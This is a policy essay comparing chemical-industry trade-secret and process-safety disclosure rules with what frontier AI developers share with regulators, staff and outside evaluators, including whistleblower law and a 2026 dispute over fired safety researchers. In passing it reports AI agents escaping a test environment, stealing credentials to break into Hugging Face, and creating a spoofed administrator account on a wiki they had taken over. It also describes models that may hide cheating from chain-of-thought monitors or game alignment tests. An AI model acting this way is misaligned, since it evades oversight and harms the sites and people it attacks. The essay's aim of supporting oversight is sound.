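Claims that need substantiation last ten years. The first reached that limit on 22 June 2026, and Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) confirms that claims have begun to expire. Under the timetable in EPA's *Expiration and Extension of Confidential Business Information (CBI) Claims* (2026), the agency must notify the company at least 60 days before a claim expires. The company must request an extension at least 30 days before the claim expires and show why it still needs secrecy. Each extension can last up to ten years, and a company may receive any number of them.

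All claims to keep a particular chemical's identity secret expire on the same date, which EPA sets based on when it first approved such a claim. A company that claimed the same identity later may therefore get less than ten years before it has to justify secrecy again.

EPA's *TSCA CBI Claim Expiration and Extension Requests* (2026), a set of slides for companies, says that EPA must review every extension request, not just a sample. If a company misses the deadline, its claim expires without further notice. If EPA is late with its own notice or review, it keeps the information confidential until it catches up.

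If secrecy claims expire, the public does not have to find and challenge every old one. A secret worth millions in 2016 may be common knowledge in the industry ten years later, and the company may not bother to renew its claim. An expiry date is less useful to someone who needs the information in the first year.

### What EPA finds when it checks

EPA's reviews give some idea of how often companies claim too much secrecy. *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program* covers cases received between 22 June 2016 and 1 April 2025, and EPA had reached a final decision in 10,693 of them.

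| Decision | Cases | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approved all the claims it reviewed | 6,483 | 61% |
| Denied all the claims it reviewed | 3,042 | 28% |
| Approved some and denied others | 1,168 | 11% |

EPA denied at least part of the company's claim in about two cases out of five. This is a high rate, given that the companies knew they had to provide evidence and certify it. But the figures do not show how many claims were dishonest. A denial could mean that the information was already public, or that the company had a real secret and explained it badly. The figures also leave out the categories that Congress exempted from review, where over-claiming could be more or less common.

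The results may be getting worse for companies. An earlier edition of EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program* gives the totals up to 1 October 2024. Subtracting these from the later totals suggests that over the next six months EPA rejected every claim in 196 cases and approved every claim in 150. These numbers are small, though, and EPA warns that it sometimes corrects earlier figures.

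EPA is also behind on its reviews. It had 5,862 cases under review in July 2024 and 7,121 that October. It attributed the increase largely to a round of reporting by chemical companies. By April 2025 the number was about 7,400. Under section 14, a claim stays in force if EPA fails to decide within 90 days, so a company with a weak claim benefits from the delay.

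## Which of an AI developer's secrets bear on safety

The chemical rules can be firm about secrecy partly because they specify what a plant's safety documents must contain. An analyst who finds no temperature limits in the file knows the employer has left something out. AI has no agreed list like this. Comparing the plant's file with what a frontier developer holds is one way to see what such a list might contain.

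### The plant's file and the developer's

Besides the chemistry and safe limits of a process, the PSM standard in the eCFR requires information on the hazards of the chemicals, such as how toxic and stable they are and what happens if the wrong ones mix by accident. It also requires information on the equipment, including piping diagrams, relief valves, and interlocks that shut the process down.

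A frontier developer has a rough equivalent of most of these. The table lists the equivalents, and its entries on who needs what are matters of judgement.

| What the developer holds | Nearest item at a chemical plant | Safety question that needs it | Who could manage with less | What a leak would cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | The chemicals in the tank | What can the model do once someone strips out its safeguards? | Nearly everyone; testers can run the model without holding a copy | The whole model, for good |
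| Training data and methods | Process chemistry | Did training make the model safer, or only better at passing safety tests? | Regulators and the public, who can often use answers to specific questions | Rivals could copy the recipe |
| Compute (the computing power spent on training and research) | Maximum intended inventory | How large is the model, and how soon will a stronger one follow? | Most people; a range would usually do | Rivals would learn the developer's costs and plans |
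| Internal evaluation results | Toxicity, reactivity and stability data | How much harm could the model do, and how sure is the developer? | The public, given the scores and a description of the method | Test questions would lose their value; rivals would learn what unreleased models can do |
| Records of model reasoning | None; instrument readings come closest | Does the model hold back, deceive people or recognise a test? | The public, given excerpts chosen by an evaluator | Rivals could train cheaper models to imitate it |
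| Safeguard designs | Relief systems, interlocks, alarms | Will the safeguards stop misuse, or a model acting on its own? | The public, given the results of attempts to break them | Attackers could find ways round them |
| Incident logs | Incident investigation reports | What has already gone wrong, and did the developer fix it? | The public, given what happened and why | Mostly embarrassment and lawsuits; sometimes an unfixed security hole |
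| Measures of how much AI speeds up the developer's research | None | Will dangerous abilities arrive before the safeguards for them? | The public, given an estimate and its margin of error | Rivals could learn which methods speed research up |

The weights are worth more than anything else in the table, yet few people ask for a copy. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, wants far more openness than developers now offer. Her *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026) discusses a proposal under which outsiders could see any code or design that a company's researchers can see, and run any experiment they can run. The weights would still be locked away from both groups. Testers can learn a great deal by running a model on the developer's computers, but this can still reveal trade secrets. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models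 For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, evaluators who see the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words could work out its size and parts of its architecture.

Training details are harder to share, but outsiders can sometimes learn what they need by asking a narrow question. In early 2026 METR asked Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI whether any of their models could reason in "neuralese", an internal code that people can't read, rather than in English. According to Cotra, all four said no. Their answers matter because one way to catch a model misbehaving is to read its reasoning. The answers also revealed almost nothing to competitors about how the companies train their models.

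Answering other questions takes much more information. Developers report how their models score on tests of alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers intend. But Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game those tests. To find out, an analyst would need to know what the training contained, and public descriptions are too general for that. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes Anthropic's account of the data behind two Claude 4 models: a "proprietary mix" of public web pages, material from third parties and contractors, data from users who opted in, and data generated inside the company. An analyst can't tell from this description whether the data included test material.

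A summary of internal results can also hide weak methods. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a survey of how its models were used internally to support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk, because of the sample size, the framing and the level of detail in the questions. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the survey questions among the unpublished evidence that Anthropic shared. Someone who saw only the headline result would have had trouble finding these faults.

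Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These records help evaluators tell whether a model failed a test because it couldn't do the task or because it refused or held back. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR the raw chains of thought from their most capable internal models for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), so they evidently considered the risk of sharing them with a small group acceptable.

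Incident logs seem the hardest to defend as trade secrets. A PSM incident report must describe what happened, the factors that contributed and any recommendations, and the employer must review it with the staff whose work it concerns. A similar report on an AI incident would often reveal little about how the model works. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while solving tasks. They also created an account that looked like the administrator's, with one Cyrillic letter in place of a Latin one. OpenAI apparently knew about this many months before it became public. These facts would have helped anyone who runs a website, but hardly any competitor. METR's president, Chris Painter, argued in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI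 agent incidents* (2026) that policymakers need reliable facts about what people have observed AI systems do. Incident logs would contain many of those facts.

Chemical plants have no equivalent to measures of research speed, since a reactor doesn't help design the next reactor. An estimate of that speed could be enough for the public, but anyone who wants to check it needs data that would be valuable to rivals. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw at Anthropic, which includes training metrics, the compute used in each domain, scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future model.

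### Four reasons for withholding

Developers tend to give only brief reasons for withholding information. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explains that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors and some is "commercially sensitive, like compute or training information". Anthropic justified redactions in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) differently, saying the information "could accelerate other AI developers". Security specialists also worry that someone will steal the model itself. These four harms would come from different people, so they call for different limits on access.

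To protect the commercial value of information, a developer needs to keep it from competitors, but not from a regulator or an evaluator who works for nobody else. Anthropic and OpenAI fear that evaluators working inside their offices will take proprietary information to rivals, according to anonymous sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). The measures under discussion include having employees watch the evaluators at work and banning evaluators from working inside two developers at once. The ban addresses this fear well, although an evaluator could still move to a rival the following month unless the contract also set a waiting period. Employee observers are more troublesome, because staff may speak less freely with a colleague in the room. Commercial value also fades, so a developer could publish some of this information a few years later.

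Preventing theft of the model requires technical limits, because a thief doesn't sign a confidentiality agreement and a password stolen from an honest evaluator can do as much damage as a dishonest evaluator. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) set out seven security risks of outside access after workshops and consultations with 39 experts. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, ran the project with support from Google. The risks include theft of the model, stolen credentials and access that outlasts the evaluation. Developers can reduce these three by keeping the weights on their own machines and closing accounts when the work ends, neither of which requires them to hide a test result or an incident report.

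A developer has reason to withhold information that would help people misuse a model, even from the general public, who are not competitors. The dangerous part is usually the working detail, such as the exact prompt that gets round a safeguard. The developer can disclose that the weakness exists and how serious it is, perhaps after fixing it, and give the prompt only to people it has vetted. It might even want competitors to have the prompt, since their models may have the same flaw. Giving testers access to a model can also be dangerous, because someone with a version that never refuses requests could use it to plan a real cyberattack. The developer therefore has to check who the testers are and record what they do.

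Governments can also draw this limit badly. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that the government cited national security, amid a disagreement over a security flaw that adversaries might exploit. Anthropic cut off all its customers to avoid breaking the order. A rule based on nationality shuts out foreign safety researchers and does not stop Americans from misusing the models.

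Developers also worry that disclosure would speed up their rivals, which could harm the public as well as the developer's business. If every developer learns sooner how to train stronger models, everyone has less time to make those models safe. Even a developer with no interest in profit would therefore want to keep this information from other laboratories, including those that posed no commercial threat. It could still show the information to a regulator, because regulators don't build models.

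This reason is also the easiest to apply too broadly. Some information would speed up a rival's safety work, which is good for everyone. Cotra says that AI companies learn about each other's work mainly from what they publish, because social and legal obstacles make it hard to share details privately. Researchers read each other's reports to learn how to train and monitor models, but often find too little detail to copy the methods. A policy of redacting whatever might help another developer would also remove the details that help with safety.

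One discovery can raise several of these worries. If a developer found a cheap training method that doubled a model's skill at hacking, rivals would want the method, criminals would want the model, and other laboratories might rush to catch up. The developer could show an evaluator the method and the test results under a confidentiality agreement, without handing over the weights. It could also tell the public that the model has become much better at hacking and how it has responded, without describing the method.

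### Whether the chemical rule fits

The pump contractor at the rubber plant could work safely if warned about burst pipes, and that warning would not reveal the recipe to a rival. In AI, the warning can itself be the secret. A developer that announces that its models now do half its research tells competitors what is possible, and the evidence for the claim could show them how to achieve it. One of Reuters' sources, familiar with past dealings with the developers, said that what the developers regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with information needed to judge a model's risk. This overlap can lead to arguments and redactions. In METR's assessment of Anthropic, for example, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

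A leak from an AI developer could also do more damage than one from a chemical plant. A rival who steals a catalyst recipe still has to build a plant, and the theft doesn't make an accident more likely at any plant. Someone who copies a model's weights has a finished product and can remove its safeguards, and no court can get back every copy. The leak can therefore create the hazard that the analyst came to assess. Paragraph (p) covers only trade secrets, not knowledge that is dangerous in itself, even though the PSM standard's list of chemicals includes the nerve agent sarin.

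At a chemical plant, an employer's duty to provide "all information necessary to comply" is fairly clear, because the standard names the documents and engineers share a body of accepted good practice. AI developers have no such list of documents, and Cotra says that researchers have not agreed on how to test whether AI systems might work against human control as they grow more capable. Without a list or agreed tests, "all information necessary" could mean everything the developer has or only what the developer considers relevant.

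METR had only narrow access for the *Frontier Risk Report*, because each of its questions had to have an obvious connection to the risk that models might act against human control. It could ask about neuralese, but it couldn't ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Cotra complains that this left no room to discover dangers nobody had thought of, but also accepts that letting everyone see all AI research would destroy enormously valuable intellectual property and give up much of the US lead over China.

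That is a drawback of publication, though, and paragraph (p) requires only controlled disclosure. OSHA wrote the clause for analysts who can't judge a reactor from a warning alone. An outside evaluator's job is closer to the hazard-analysis team's than to the pump contractor's, because the evaluator needs the data to check a developer's estimate, just as the team needed the recipe to check the 40-minute limit. When the evidence of danger is also the secret, the evaluator has even more reason to see it and the developer to insist on confidentiality.

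The risk of losing the weights affects how evaluators should get access more than whether they should have it. An evaluator who can run the model on the developer's machines will rarely need a copy, just as a hazard analyst at a chemical plant needs the recipe but not a drum of the catalyst. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* lists other protections that companies elsewhere already use, including on-site reading rooms, escorts and staff screening, and concludes that they can likely deal with the security risks. That conclusion is a judgement, and thieves backed by a foreign state would put these protections under more strain than most industries have faced.

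Developers have also shown that controlled disclosure can work. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), along with more evidence in writing and in conversation. Anthropic again shared an unredacted version of its report on the Claude Opus 4.6 model, and METR (2026) addressed the public version's redactions in its review. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access like that of its own employees.

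Its reasoning is close to OSHA's. The company can't publish everything, so it shows the evidence to people who can judge it. This can produce a real second opinion. METR drew on a private version of the August report for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risks were low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Unlike a chemical employer, Anthropic chose this arrangement.

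The missing list is a harder problem, but the PSM standard contains part of an answer. If the original technical information about a process no longer exists, the employer may develop it alongside the hazard analysis, in enough detail to support the analysis. The employer can't simply say that nobody knows. Cotra wants something similar for AI, arguing that companies' current safety claims are too vague to verify, so companies and outside investigators should first produce much more evidence. Employee-like access also helps, because an evaluator who can look around doesn't have to name every document in advance.

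A regulator could start by requiring developers to disclose a short list of evaluation results, safeguard tests and incident reports, and add to it over time. The list would quickly go out of date, and a developer could comply with it fully while withholding information about a danger that nobody had thought to include.

Confidentiality probably does more harm to safety work in AI than at a chemical plant. A hazard-analysis team can rely on published chemistry and standard methods, so it loses little by working in private. AI evaluators are still inventing their methods and need criticism from other researchers. For months, only a very small group at METR could see and discuss everything that went into the *Frontier Risk Report*. When the redactions were finished and the group could talk to more of its peers, those peers raised many considerations that the group had missed. Paragraph (p)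 would have given METR the evidence, but it would not have let METR discuss that evidence with those peers any sooner.

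## What an AI developer's own staff may see and say

METR's team at Anthropic now has access like an employee's, so what it can find out depends on what Anthropic shows its employees. Staff are also usually the first to notice when something is wrong. US law has detailed rules about whom they may tell, but few about what the company must let them see.

### What safety staff can see

A developer has good reasons to limit which of its staff know its secrets. Such limits help show that it takes reasonable measures to protect them, and each extra person who knows a secret is someone a rival could hire or a spy could approach. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had adopted a policy of "information tenting". While the company was developing its o1 model, staff had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in a shared office. Spying is also a concern.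 In 2026 the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer who had allegedly bugged an executive meeting room, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026).

These limits become a safety problem when they keep information from the people who assess the danger. Suppose a training team penalises a model whenever its chain of thought mentions cheating. The model may stop mentioning it but continue to cheat. A safety team that reads the chains of thought will find nothing wrong, and may conclude that the model is honest unless the team knows about the penalty. The team can't ask about a training method it doesn't know exists, just as a hazard analyst can't ask about an unknown ingredient that the documents omit.

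Developers promise some internal disclosure in their safety frameworks. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic said it would give ordinary staff summaries of its reports on models' capabilities and safeguards, with highly sensitive details removed. A smaller group would get nearly complete versions so they could point out technical problems. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 relies more on committees. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff, reviews the evidence about a model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards, then advises the company's leaders. The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above that group and, according to the OpenAI Foundation, oversees safety and security practices across OpenAI.

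Both arrangements depend heavily on reports, which contain only what their writers knew and chose to include. A writer who lacked access to restricted information can't include much. A committee can ask for more, and a board committee has the standing to insist, but an ordinary safety researcher has less standing to do so.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes somewhat further. Developers can voluntarily sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, though Meta declined. The act uses the term "systemic risk" for large-scale harm from the most capable models. Signatories promise to give the people responsible for managing this risk the resources they need, including information, staff, money and computing power. Teams that evaluate models should also get adequate access to the model and to information about it. The developer first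 decides what is adequate, but the European Commission enforces the act and may disagree.

Paragraph (p)(1) of the process-safety rule requires a chemical company to give its hazard analyst the information she needs, even if it is a trade secret and even if she hasn't asked for it. A safety researcher at an AI developer who is refused such information can complain to a manager or raise the refusal through an internal channel, but no equivalent law in the United States entitles the researcher to it.

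A legislature could write a similar rule for AI developers. It would name specific functions, such as testing for dangerous capabilities, designing safeguards, writing risk reports, investigating incidents and approving releases. Developers would have to give the people who perform them all the information they need, whether or not it is a trade secret. Developers could still restrict access to the model weights and keep projects secret from other staff. This would probably harm a developer less than any other kind of disclosure, because the recipients already work there and have signed confidentiality agreements.

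The main objection to a law entitling safety researchers to the details of every training method is that many of them could also build models, so rivals would have a strong reason to hire them. A developer might respond by keeping its safety team very small, which would leave its models less well tested. OSHA accepted a milder version of this risk at chemical plants. The law would also be hard to enforce until there is an agreed list of what an AI developer's safety file should contain.

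Paragraph (c)(3) lets any chemical plant employee, including those outside the safety team, read the hazard analysis, though they must follow a request procedure to see the trade secrets in it. The nearest equivalent in AI would let any engineer at an AI developer read its internal risk reports. Anthropic's 2024 promise to circulate summaries was similar, but a company can change its own policy.

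### The exit agreements of 2024

Until 2024, the best-known limits on what AI staff could say came from contracts they signed when they left. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, stood to lose nearly $2 million in vested equity unless he signed a promise never to disparage the company. He refused, and OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's severance and nondisclosure terms were illegally restrictive, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024).

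Unlike a confidentiality agreement, a non-disparagement agreement forbids a former employee to call the company reckless even if the criticism reveals nothing a competitor could use. A developer can't justify that by the need to protect trade secrets, which may be partly why OpenAI gave it up so quickly. Confidentiality agreements, which are easier to defend, remain in place.

In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because they protect people who report lawbreaking, and the risks that worried the signatories mostly didn't involve any. The letter, which appears in full in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*,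 asked companies to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent organisation with relevant expertise. The signatories accepted that trade secrets needed protection, but they also asked companies not to punish staff who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

### What the federal immunity covers

The United States already had a law, 18 USC 1833(b), for people who reveal trade secrets to report wrongdoing. Congress added it to the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 late in the legislative process. According to the law firm Troutman, it was meant to ensure that employers "cannot bully whistleblowers" by threatening to sue them for trade secret theft. The official text is in govinfo's *Economic espionage*. Each part of the provision limits who can rely on it.

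The immunity covers only individuals, so a researcher can claim it but a testing organisation can't. Contractors and consultants can claim it as well as employees.

The individual is immune from criminal and civil liability under any federal or state trade secret law. The text does not mention claims for breach of contract. A court might refuse to enforce a confidentiality agreement against someone who reported a crime, but it would need a legal basis outside this text. The immunity also does not stop an employer from firing the person.

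The immunity covers revealing the secret. It does not authorise other unlawful acts, and Congress gave "unlawful access of material by unauthorized means" as an example. An engineer who reports what she learned in her own work is protected, but if she breaks into a colleague's files to get proof, she may be liable for the break-in.

The disclosure must be made in confidence, either to a lawyer or to a federal, state or local government official. Telling the European Commission's AI Office would not count, even though it regulates the same models. Disclosure to an official may be direct or indirect, but the text does not define "indirectly". A researcher who asked an outside evaluator to pass a message to a government agency could try to rely on that word, but doing so would be risky.

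The person must make the disclosure "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". She must suspect a violation, but she does not have to be right about it. Suppose a researcher believes that a model could escape its developer's control, but that no law forbids the developer from running it. She has no immunity if she reveals a trade secret to explain why the model could escape.

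A separate clause protects a person who discloses a trade secret in a court document, if they file it under seal. Someone who sues an employer for retaliating against them for reporting suspected lawbreaking may also give the secret to their lawyer and use it in the case, if any filing that contains it is under seal.

Employers must mention the immunity in any employee contract that governs confidential information, or refer in the contract to a policy document that explains how to report suspected violations. An employer that doesn't give an employee this notice can't recover punitive damages or legal fees from that employee, but it can still sue for its actual losses.

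The requirement to suspect lawbreaking is easier to meet at a chemical plant. The Occupational Safety and Health Act obliges every employer to keep the workplace free of recognised hazards that are likely to kill or seriously injure employees. A worker who thinks a reactor is about to explode therefore almost always suspects a violation too, and can tell OSHA about the secret catalyst. US law imposes no such general duty on AI developers for the dangers of their models, so an employee who reports that a model is dangerous may not be reporting lawbreaking.

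New AI laws shrink this gap even when they don't address whistleblowers. Under California's SB 53, a large frontier developer must follow its own published safety framework and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. If a company commits in its framework to running a certain test before release, an employee who knows it skipped the test can report a suspected violation. Employees can report more when the framework is more specific, which gives a cautious company a reason to keep it vague.

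### California, Congress and the European Union

SB 53 also protects some staff who report dangers that involve no violation of law. A frontier developer may not use a contract or policy to prevent certain employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk, and may not retaliate against them for doing so. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, and may report it to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with similar duties who has the authority to investigate or fix it. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

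The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments reduced the number of people who qualify. An engineer on the training team who sees something alarming would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking. The danger must also amount to a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

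California's law is restricted by job, as paragraph (p)(1) is, and covers much the same people, those who do the safety work. OSHA's aim was to give these people information, while California's law lets them pass information on but gives them no right to receive it. If a developer withholds information from its safety staff, they have less to report.

The table takes an engineer whose job does include managing serious risks, and who reveals a trade secret without the company's permission.

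| Whom she tells, and about what | Immune from trade secret claims under 18 USC 1833(b)? | Protected from retaliation under SB 53? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The state attorney general, about a false statement on catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| The state attorney general, about a catastrophic danger that breaks no law | No | Yes |
| Her own lawyer, about a suspected violation | Yes | Not listed |
| The European AI Office, about a suspected violation | No | No |
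| An outside evaluator, about either | No | No |
| A journalist, about either | No | No |

In the second row, California forbids the company from punishing her, but federal law does not expressly protect her from a trade secret claim. A court might well treat such a lawsuit as retaliation, but she would bear the risk that it did not.

Retaliation is also hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it fired her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies doing. They argue that almost nobody could prove retaliation in a case like this. SB 53 makes it easier for the employees it covers. They have to show only that their report contributed to the company's action, and the company must then show by clear and convincing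 evidence that it would have done the same anyway. But concerns about child safety would probably not meet the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with bipartisan support in May 2025, would set a national rule. It would protect current and former workers, including contractors, who report a violation of federal law or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to their employer, regulators, law enforcement or Congress, and no contract could waive their rights. The bill has no threshold of 50 victims. Federal protection specific to AI had still not been enacted in August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues urged Congress to expand the whistleblower proposals before it. As introduced, the bill would not protect disclosures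 to outside evaluators.

The EU's AI Act extends the 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the act. The act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so anyone who reports that a developer is ignoring such a risk is also reporting a breach. This has much the same effect as the general duty at a chemical plant. Workers can report inside the company or to the authorities, and the AI Office opened its own reporting channel in November 2025.

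The directive also allows workers to go public in some cases, for example if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent. Workers who meet the directive's conditions may lawfully disclose trade secrets in a report. The EU's trade secrets directive adds an exception for people who reveal "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" to protect the general public interest, so the conduct does not always have to be illegal. It also lets workers tell their representatives a secret when the representatives need it to do their job. A union official at an American chemical plant can get similar access through paragraph (p)(3), but has to file a request.

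### The OpenAI dismissals of 2026

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company and the researchers disagree about most of the important facts.

In July OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published its report in late August. Korbak and Balesni worked on OpenAI's side of the investigation, Korbak as METR's technical point of contact, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

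On 1 September the news site The Information published an article about OpenAI's new model Astra, whose design reportedly improves its performance but makes its reasoning harder for people to read. The design resembles the "neuralese" that METR had asked companies about earlier in the year, so its details were both a secret and information about a hazard. Eight days later the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) sent OpenAI questions that mentioned "opaque recurrence" and "recurrent depth" and asked how such changes would affect oversight of its agents.

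OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak. According to Free Press Journal's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, the company suspected the three researchers of passing details of model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. At meetings in September, security staff asked them to open their own phones and then to show their messages on Signal, an encrypted chat app. Some of the chats had disappearing messages switched on.

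The Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October. OpenAI said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and had broken the trust its work depends on. It repeated this in a public statement on 9 October. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes it as saying that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as adding that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations. It did not publicly identify them, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

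The researchers answered in a four-page open letter on 8 October. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), citing TechCrunch, lists the letter's addressees as the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. The three researchers denied leaking concerns about Astra to The Information or acting improperly in their dealings with METR. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, and according to the letter he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. The researchers said the abruptness of the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They also feared OpenAI would use the case to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access.

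Korbak said OpenAI had told him, in conversation but not in writing, that it fired him because of how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company had accused her of opening an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her access to it for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it, but nobody did. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

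Outsiders can't check most of this without seeing the messages and the company's rules. Disappearing messages are consistent with either account, since people use them both to hide things and for ordinary privacy. OpenAI may have good reasons for not describing the violations, such as the privacy of the people involved or the risk of revealing the information again. But without a description, the remaining staff must guess which conversations could get them fired, and cautious people will assume that many could. However, a researcher who removes sensitive details before sharing a document is deciding alone what a rival could learn from it, and a company with valuable secrets would reasonably want someone else to check.

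OpenAI had an earlier dispute of this kind in April 2024, when it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

On 29 October, within weeks of the 2026 case, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asking him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). The letter contained eleven sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November. They asked what the three people OpenAI had fired had shared, with whom, and why the company considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether it had fired anyone else for raising concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies.

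According to the same letter, which cites The New York Times, two OpenAI employees told executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI did not mention these warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Casar on 31 August. If this account is right, the employees saw the danger and reported it inside the company, but lawmakers learned of it from a newspaper.

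Whichever account of the firings is correct, neither the federal whistleblower immunity nor SB 53 protects disclosure to METR or to Greenblatt, although SB 53 could cover concerns that the researchers raised with their managers. The company almost entirely controls what its employees may tell an outside evaluator.

At a chemical plant, the law settles part of this in advance. Under (p)(1), an employer must give the necessary secrets to an outside investigator it brings in after an accident, so an engineer who answers the investigator's questions is helping the employer meet that duty. The rule would not help an engineer who sent the same information to a well-meaning expert with no role in the plant's safety work. Applied to OpenAI, it would have entitled METR, which the company had appointed, to the necessary secrets, but not Greenblatt, if he had no such role. It would also have required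 OpenAI to work out what METR needed for the investigation, instead of leaving so much to the judgement of the employee who answered METR's questions.

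## What outside evaluators are shown and allowed to publish

OpenAI invited METR to investigate the Hugging Face breach, but on narrow terms. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that three researchers spent six days in OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved in the breach, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

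Every contract with an outside evaluator has to settle how much the evaluator sees and who decides what becomes public. An evaluator who sees too little can miss a danger, and even one with full access may be unable to warn anyone if the developer or plant controls publication. At a chemical plant, paragraph (p)(1) settles access by law. AI developers and evaluators mostly negotiate access, and the developer can usually refuse a deal.

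### What an evaluator can miss

An evaluation gives a false negative when the evaluator fails to find a dangerous ability that the model has. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* proposes three levels of access, each including everything in the level below.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | What the evaluator can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
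| AL1 | Black-box: query it before release, with safety filters off and in a version that doesn't refuse; read its chain of thought | The standing instructions it runs under, dangerous topics in its training data, its safeguards and how well they perform | Find obvious weaknesses; tell a refusal from a lack of ability |
| AL2 | Grey-box: also train it further on new examples and see the probabilities behind its answers | Also its settings and how the developer ran its own tests | Bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss; attack the safeguards more precisely |
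| AL3 | White-box: also see and change what happens inside the network | Also the make-up of the training data and the full internal test reports | Look for hidden behaviour; check the developer's claims against its records |

If an evaluator asks the public version of a model for help with a biological weapon and it refuses, the evaluator learns that the safeguards held against that question, but not whether the model could help someone who got around them. AL1 addresses this by giving the evaluator a version that doesn't refuse, along with its chain of thought.

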